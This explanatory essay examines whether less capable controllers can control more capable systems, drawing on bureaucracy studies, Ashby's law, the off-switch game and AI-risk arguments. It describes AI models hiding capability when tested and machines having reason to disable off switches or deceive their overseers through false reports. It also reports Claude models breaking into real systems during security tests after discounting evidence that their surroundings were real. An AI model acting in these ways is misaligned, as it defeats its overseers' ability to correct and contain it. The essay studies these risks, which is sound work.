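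In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of pollution inspections for a random group of factories but did not let the regulator choose where the extra inspections took place. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator was better than random selection at finding the worst polluters, and the researchers estimated that inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

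Middle managers can also have useful knowledge about the people below them. In *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (2021), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues studied a scheme in Paraguay that used mobile phones to monitor government advisers who visit farmers. Before the researchers assigned the phones at random, they asked local supervisors which advisers should get them first. The advisers the supervisors had chosen improved more than the others when monitored.

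But those at the top can sometimes gain control by getting information without going through their subordinates. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, studied a programme that paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million Indian farmers. In randomly chosen areas, the government told local officials that callers would ask farmers whether they had received their money. The number of farmers who never received it fell by 7.8%, at a cost of 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. Autonomy helped in Punjab because the officers knew more than the auditor about how to buy cheaply. The Indian government did not need such expertise, since a farmer could easily say whether the money had arrived.

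### Hiring, dismissal, budgets and force

The officials in India presumably cared about the calls because their superiors could affect their careers. Information about what subordinates do may have little effect if nobody can act on it. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt to reduce absence among government nurses in the Indian state of Rajasthan. A charity recorded whether the nurses were at work, and the government penalised the worst offenders. Attendance improved greatly at first. But local health administrators then let the nurses claim more and more "exempt days", so the absences that the charity still recorded no longer had the same consequences. After about 18 months the scheme had no effect.

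Max Weber thought that appointed officials fit more firmly into a hierarchy than elected ones, because their careers depend on their superiors and not on voters or party bosses. However, he also described how disciplinary procedures and secure positions limit a superior's arbitrary power over officials (*Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, 1922).

Power over careers can be an effective means of control. *Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019) describes an experiment with 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab. Inspectors in the experimental group could choose their next posting, with the best performers choosing first. This increased the annual growth of tax revenue by 30–41%. The government had to control something the inspectors wanted and measure their performance, but it did not have to tell them how to collect more tax.

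Power over careers can produce the wrong behaviour if superiors measure the wrong thing. Bandiera and colleagues found that procurement officers in Punjab were much more likely to name incomplete paperwork than overpaying as a severe obstacle to promotion. The government's stated goal was value for money, but its control over careers gave officers a stronger reason to worry about paperwork.

Superiors can influence results before giving any orders, by choosing whom to hire and setting budgets. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) analyses 16 million public purchases in Russia and attributes 39% of the variation in prices paid for very similar items to which officials and organisations did the buying. A government that can choose its buyers, and tell good ones from bad, can therefore save money without supervising each purchase.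 Setting a budget limits what subordinates can do and requires equally little supervision. A department with no money for a new building cannot start one, however much its staff know about construction.

Dismissal is most effective when the employer can find replacements. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally, hoping that the country could not do without their skills. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Their expertise made them hard to replace quickly, but supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept many flights running during the years it took the government to train new staff.

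Force can make people obey even when they gain nothing by obeying, and it explains much of a dictator's control that information does not. But a dictator cannot personally coerce millions of people, so soldiers and police have to carry out the orders. Each of them obeys partly because they expect the others to obey. When that expectation changes, the ruler can lose power quickly. Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years when the army changed sides on 22 December 1989, and soldiers shot him three days later.

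## Whether a less capable controller can control a more capable system

Company directors often control engineers who understand the company's products far better than they do. But directors and engineers are about equally good at reasoning, and each can usually work out what the other is trying to do. A system could instead be more capable than its controller in general, meaning better at finding actions that achieve goals, whatever the goals are. Some researchers argue that nobody could control such a system, and several appeal to Ashby's law. They mostly have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, since it already outperforms people at many tasks.

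### The argument from variety

The simplest version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A controller needs enough variety in its responses to match the disturbances it faces.
2. A more capable system can produce more variety than its controller.
3. The controller's goal requires it to offset that variety.
4. The controller will therefore fail to reach its goal.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses Ashby's law in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), alongside arguments from many other fields, to support the conclusion that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Control can be partial, and Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds with the example of a self-driving car. If the passenger tells it to stop, a car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it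 guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy also points out that no machine can obey the order "Disobey!", since obeying it would mean disobeying it, so complete explicit control is impossible. Soldiers can't obey that order either, but a general loses nothing by never giving it. Proving that control can't be complete doesn't settle whether it can be good enough.

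Remmelt Ellen defends a more sweeping version. *Limits to Control* (2025) describes a field of research that looks for absolute limits on control, which come from physics or from the way systems signal information. Ellen is concerned with fully autonomous AI, meaning machinery that keeps learning and maintains itself without people. The argument, which draws on the work of Forrest Landry, runs roughly as follows:

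1. Such machinery can keep its effects on the world safe only by detecting, modelling and correcting them.
2. It has far more effects than it can detect or model.
3. Some of the uncorrected effects help the machinery to survive and spread, so they accumulate, as useful mutations do in evolution.
4. Machinery needs different conditions from people. Melting silicon to make chips, for example, takes more than 1,400 °C.
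5. The machinery will therefore eventually make the environment unfit for people.

Here the controller that fails is the machinery itself, so making it more intelligent or better-intentioned would not help. The second step is almost certainly true, but it is also true of a thermostat, which keeps a room warm without information about individual air molecules. Ellen's argument also requires that the lethal effects be among the uncorrected ones. A fall in oxygen large enough to kill everyone would be easy to measure long before it was fatal. Ellen replies that human bodies depend on innumerable other conditions too. This is a good reason to measure more of them, but it does not prove that a fatal change would escape every measurement. The third step is more worrying if many machines compete, because those that devote the fewest resources to protecting people might spread fastest.

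The first premise of the simpler argument is true if we count only disturbances that need different responses. Gershenson's stronger version, which requires a controller to be at least as complex as what it controls, would rule out control by thermostats as well as control over AI.

### Capability and variety

The second premise treats capability as a kind of variety, but a system can have more of one without having more of the other. In a typical chess position, a grandmaster and a beginner would have the same 35 or so legal moves, or about 5.1 bits of variety. The grandmaster wins by choosing better among them, so counting moves would not predict the result. An electronic random-number generator can produce millions of bits a second, far more than any person, yet its owner can control it by unplugging it. Ashby identified intelligence with the power of appropriate selection, which is closer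 to the grandmaster's advantage.

Greater capability can still add disturbances. A capable system may invent a tool or discover an action that its controller did not know was possible. This adds a row to the table, and the controller has no response prepared for it. A better second premise would therefore be that a more capable system can find disturbances that its controller cannot offset, though whether it will look for them depends on its goals.

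### What the goal requires

Someone who asks a chess program to beat a friend doesn't have to offset any of the program's moves. The better the program plays, the more likely that person is to get the result they want. A surgeon's skill also gives a patient more options, though the patient couldn't perform any of the operations. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter making much the same point, that a machine's intelligence is no threat if the machine only helps people.

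A controller with a coarse goal also needs few responses. A town council that uses AI to plan 10,000 bus journeys a day may care only about the total cost, the fares and whether every district has a service. It can control these without checking each journey. As AI takes on more work, the number of decisions that need a person could stay the same, though this isn't guaranteed.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes how people may also hand over the important decisions. If AI becomes much better at making decisions, people will give it most of the decisions where competence matters, and it may take others by manipulating the people involved. People would then no longer control the future, which could turn out badly by their own values. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that direct control becomes harder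 when machines do nearly all productive work, including management and the design of new machines.

AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are. For example, a pilot is still in charge of an airliner whose computers calculate faster than any human. This is good evidence about software with a narrow task, but weaker evidence about systems that manage whole companies, because their owners may no longer be able to tell whether the results are good. It is easy to check whether a system has kept an aircraft cabin at 22 °C, but hard to check whether it has run a company in its owner's interest.

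### An opponent that moves last

If a more capable system works against its controller, the controller is in a much worse position than the law of requisite variety suggests. Wiener distinguished two devils a scientist might face. One is disorder in nature, which makes discoveries difficult but does not adapt to defeat the scientist. The other is an opponent that wants to win and will use tricks to do so. Ashby's disturbances, such as cold nights and gusts of wind, are mostly of the first kind.

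In the table game with three rows and three columns, R wants outcome a, which occurs once in each row and once in each column. Whichever player sees the other's move before choosing decides whether R gets a, so an opponent who chooses second can always prevent it.

| Information | How often R gets outcome a |
|---|---|
| R sees D's row before choosing a column | always |
| Neither sees the other's move, and R chooses at random | one time in three |
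| D sees R's column before choosing a row, and wants to prevent a | never |

Each player has three moves in every case, so their variety stays the same and only who can respond to whom changes. If R has to move first, choosing at random helps only if R can keep the choice secret from D. Speed also matters, because the faster player can usually arrange to move last. An AI system that takes thousands of actions while its supervisor reads one report can respond to the supervisor far more often than the supervisor can respond to it.

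An opponent can do even more damage if R relies on it for information. Suppose R no longer sees the row but trusts D's report of it, and D always plays row 1. If D truthfully reports row 1, R plays β and the outcome is a. If D reports row 2, R plays α and the outcome is b. If D reports row 3, R plays γ and the outcome is c. D can now choose any of the three outcomes by choosing what to report. In Ashby's terms, D has become the controller and R is its regulator. R would do better to choose at random or find a sensor that D can't influence.

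*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) quotes Wiener's question of whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature". Draughts programs had already beaten their programmers, so a maker can lose a real contest with a machine even though every part of the machine came from its maker.

A less capable controller can succeed against a more capable system if it starts in a strong enough position and knows the correct responses. A child who has learned to play noughts and crosses correctly can draw against any opponent, and a beginner who has learned one chess ending can force checkmate with a king and queen against the lone king of the best program in the world. Greater intelligence doesn't help the opponent in these positions because no move available to it can prevent the result.

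This is harder outside a game because nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. A capable opponent might also cooperate until its position has improved, so a controller that waits for open conflict may act too late. Good behaviour during tests would then be poor evidence about later behaviour. *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports an interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that chatbots tend to act less intelligent when researchers test them. He also described a chatbot that asked researchers to be honest about whether they were testing it. If a model can recognise a test, its results partly reflect how it responds to being tested.

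### Off switches

An off switch gives the operator two choices, run and stop, so each decision carries at most 1 bit. One bit can be enough, because stopping a machine may prevent many different harms, but the operator has to know when to press the switch.

Suppose a machine becomes dangerous on 10 days out of 1,000. An alarm goes off on nine of those days, but also on 5% of the 990 safe days, which is about 50. An operator who stops the machine at every alarm prevents nine dangerous days but also stops it on about 50 safe ones. If a dangerous day could kill people, the unnecessary stops are worth it. But an operator who has seen dozens of false alarms may begin to ignore them, especially if each stop is expensive.

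Some machines also cannot stop safely. Switching off an airliner's engines in flight would be worse than most faults, and switching off a computer system that hospitals depend on could harm patients. A dead man's handle makes stopping the default for a train, which keeps running only while the driver holds the handle. The driver does not have to notice a danger or even be conscious for the train to stop. The handle does not help if the driver is awake but mistaken about the state of the track.

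*On Controllability of AI* treats off switches and similar measures as temporary. A superintelligent system (one far more capable than any person) that wanted to keep running could try to disable the switch or persuade its operator not to use it. Whether it wants to keep running depends partly on its goals and on how good it thinks the operator's judgment is.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a user who can switch off a machine. The machine is designed to do what the user wants but is uncertain what that is. For example, suppose it estimates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If the machine disables the switch and acts, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it proposes the action and the user stops it exactly when it would be harmful, the expected value is 7, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch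 alone.

If the user decides at random, however, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.5, and the machine does better by disabling it, even though the same machine would defer to a well-informed user. A machine also gets no benefit from the user's judgement if it is certain about what the user wants or has a different goal. If a controller falls far behind the machine, it could therefore lose the ability to use the switch well, and the machine could lose its reason to leave the switch enabled.

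### Mothers and staff

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that AI will become harder to control as it becomes more intelligent (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that AI systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them, and that they may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. For instance, a machine that has to finish a task has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off first, even if it started with no wish to harm people. In November 2026, *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported further warnings from Hinton and Christiano at a series of lectures.

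Hinton has said that the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes the corresponding proposal to make AI care for people as a mother cares for a helpless baby, rather than make it an obedient assistant. 听雨 writes that Hinton's attention has moved from how to constrain AI to why a superintelligence would want to treat people well.

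A baby influences its mother with very little information, since a cry carries about 1 bit. If the baby is equally likely to be hungry, tired, cold or in pain, identifying the cause takes 2 bits. The mother has to get this information by looking or by trying things until the crying stops, so she does almost all the regulating.

However, the mother also sets most of the goals. When a nurse vaccinates a screaming baby, its mother holds it still. She acts in its interest, but the baby has no control over whether it is vaccinated. A baby with a good mother is safe because she cares about it, so Hinton's analogy describes people being well looked after more than being in control. Hinton may think this is the best people can hope for, but it is a different goal from control. The analogy also doesn't explain how to build a machine that cares about people. Evolution shaped parental care over many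 millions of years, and some parents still neglect their children.

Another example is the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which can make infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. This helps the parasite reach a cat, the only kind of animal in which it can reproduce sexually. The parasite has no intelligence, but natural selection has given it a way to influence the rat's behaviour. However, it can't choose the outcome, so it is more like a thermostat with a fixed setting than a controller.

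Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who then led AI research at Meta, argued in 2023 that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves compete for dominance because they evolved to live in hierarchies. LeCun wrote that orang-utans are also intelligent but lack this drive because they are not a social species. The most intelligent people are usually not in charge, and politicians and business leaders often direct staff who are cleverer than they are. Most of those staff do not want their leader's job, and LeCun expected people to design AI to be like them.

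This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically produces a desire for power. It is a weaker reply to Hinton's point about subgoals, since a machine could resist its controller to finish a task, without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun also assumes that people can build the machine they intend.

Human staff have reasons to be loyal besides their character. They depend on their salaries, the law can punish them, and they can't take over without their colleagues' help. An AI system that could copy itself would need fewer colleagues. Even among people, these safeguards sometimes fail. When Joseph Stalin became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, the post was largely administrative, but he used its influence over appointments to defeat his rivals.

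The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, makes a less reassuring comparison, to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no adult allies, and many people want the job. The child may not be able to tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants are honest, because a dishonest applicant can behave well until hired.

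Selection can even make the problem worse. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are dishonest. They have studied what the child likes, so all 10 pass the interview, while only 72 of the 90 honest applicants do. The share of dishonest applicants rises from 10% before the interview to 12% among those who pass. An interview helps only if honest applicants are more likely to pass it than dishonest ones, and a less capable interviewer may be unable to design such an interview.

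AI developers have some advantages over a child hiring an adult to run a company. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, examine its internal workings and change its behaviour through training, none of which an employer can do with a human manager. Developers can also use one model to check another, just as the child could hire a second adult to audit the first, though the two adults might collude against the child. These methods help only to the extent that they provide information the model cannot manipulate. Both the child and the developers are safest if they look for trustworthy help before handing over control.

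### Losing control without a rival

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it, whereas the dispute so far assumes that control passes from people to AI. They ask whether people can still achieve what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, as well as whether people can constrain AI. They define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, which excludes outcomes that happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise.

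They list four requirements for control:

- The controller must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- It needs requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with disturbances.
- The goals of any subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with its own.

A controller can keep control over one goal after losing control over another. A traveller who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or cancel the holiday. Changing a smaller goal may save a larger one, whereas insisting on the original road could mean missing the flight and losing the holiday. Similarly, a delivery company can control whether parcels arrive without deciding how each driver parks.

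Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A heater that is powerful enough for a blizzard does not help if its settings never let it run at full power. A commander may have enough troops to stop an attack but have them in the wrong place. An off switch for an AI system adds to a company's intrinsic variety but not to its effective variety if the company is unwilling to press it for fear of losing its customers.

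This distinction also applies to the system that people want to control. Rules that keep a subsystem aligned usually reduce its effective variety. An AI assistant that has to ask before every purchase is less likely to waste its owner's money but more likely to miss a bargain that lasts ten minutes. Chin and colleagues add that giving a subsystem more variety can change what it aims for, because goals that were out of reach become attainable.

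AI can weaken each of the four requirements without planning to take control. People who rely on it may lose skills, which reduces their variety. It can also add disturbances. Suppose a court receives 100 genuine pieces of evidence a week and can examine all of them. If people use AI to submit 900 fakes as well, and the court can still examine only 100 pieces, a random selection will contain about ten genuine ones. The court has lost much of its control over whether its verdicts are correct, but no AI has gained that control. Scientific journals face a similar problem with fake submissions.

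The definition is so broad that missing a flight counts as losing control, and under it people have been losing control for as long as they have had goals. It is therefore important to say which goal is at stake and whether the loss is reversible. A court flooded with fakes can change its rules on evidence, since the fakes do not act to stop it. People who lose control to a capable opponent may not get a second attempt. The broader definition therefore adds to the worry about intelligent opponents but does not replace it.

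Chin and colleagues also state the law of requisite variety in its simple form, which the examples of the butler and the bacterium showed to be too strict. Their court example still holds under the corrected law, because each fake needs its own examination.

### Checking code written by AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Infobae's account of the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

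An engineer who contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500 a day. Reviewing them carefully at 300 lines an hour would take 15 hours, so the engineer cannot do it in a working day.

The problem is smaller than the number of lines suggests, because many lines are routine and need no separate decision. Engineers can also leave part of the checking to automated tests and other AI models. In mathematics, a person who could never have found a proof can run a small program that checks each step, and then only has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. But most software has no specification as complete as the statement of a theorem. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a second model may share the first one's mistakes.

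Suppose instead that engineers carefully check a random 10% of changes and recognise every flaw in them. If 20 changes contain flaws, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one change contains a flaw, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to detect repeated flaws but will probably miss a single one, even if it is decisive. Detection is even less likely if whoever writes the code can predict which changes the engineers will check.

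The filing shows how much the work has grown, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has lost control of it. The company can still choose what to build and refuse to release it. But its engineers' control over details now depends largely on tools and models that check the code for them, and on whether the engineers can tell when those tools and models have failed.

### A test connected to the internet

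In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Egan reports that even Hinton was alarmed by AI agents that had recently escaped their test environments and caused real damage.

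The testers had authority over the models and could have ended the tests at any time. That was more than enough power to prevent the break-ins, but the testers wrongly believed the models were contained and did not know there was anything to prevent.

The models' capability made this mistake more serious, since a weaker model might have failed to break in. But a system does not have to be more intelligent than its maker to escape its maker's control. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that had no intelligence, yet it spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of computers.

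In the four cases, the models were pursuing their assigned tasks rather than competing with the testers, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The company still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. The models therefore had some of the information that the testers lacked. If they had stopped and reported it, the testers could have disconnected the tests, and the models' greater ability to notice such evidence would have given the testers more control.
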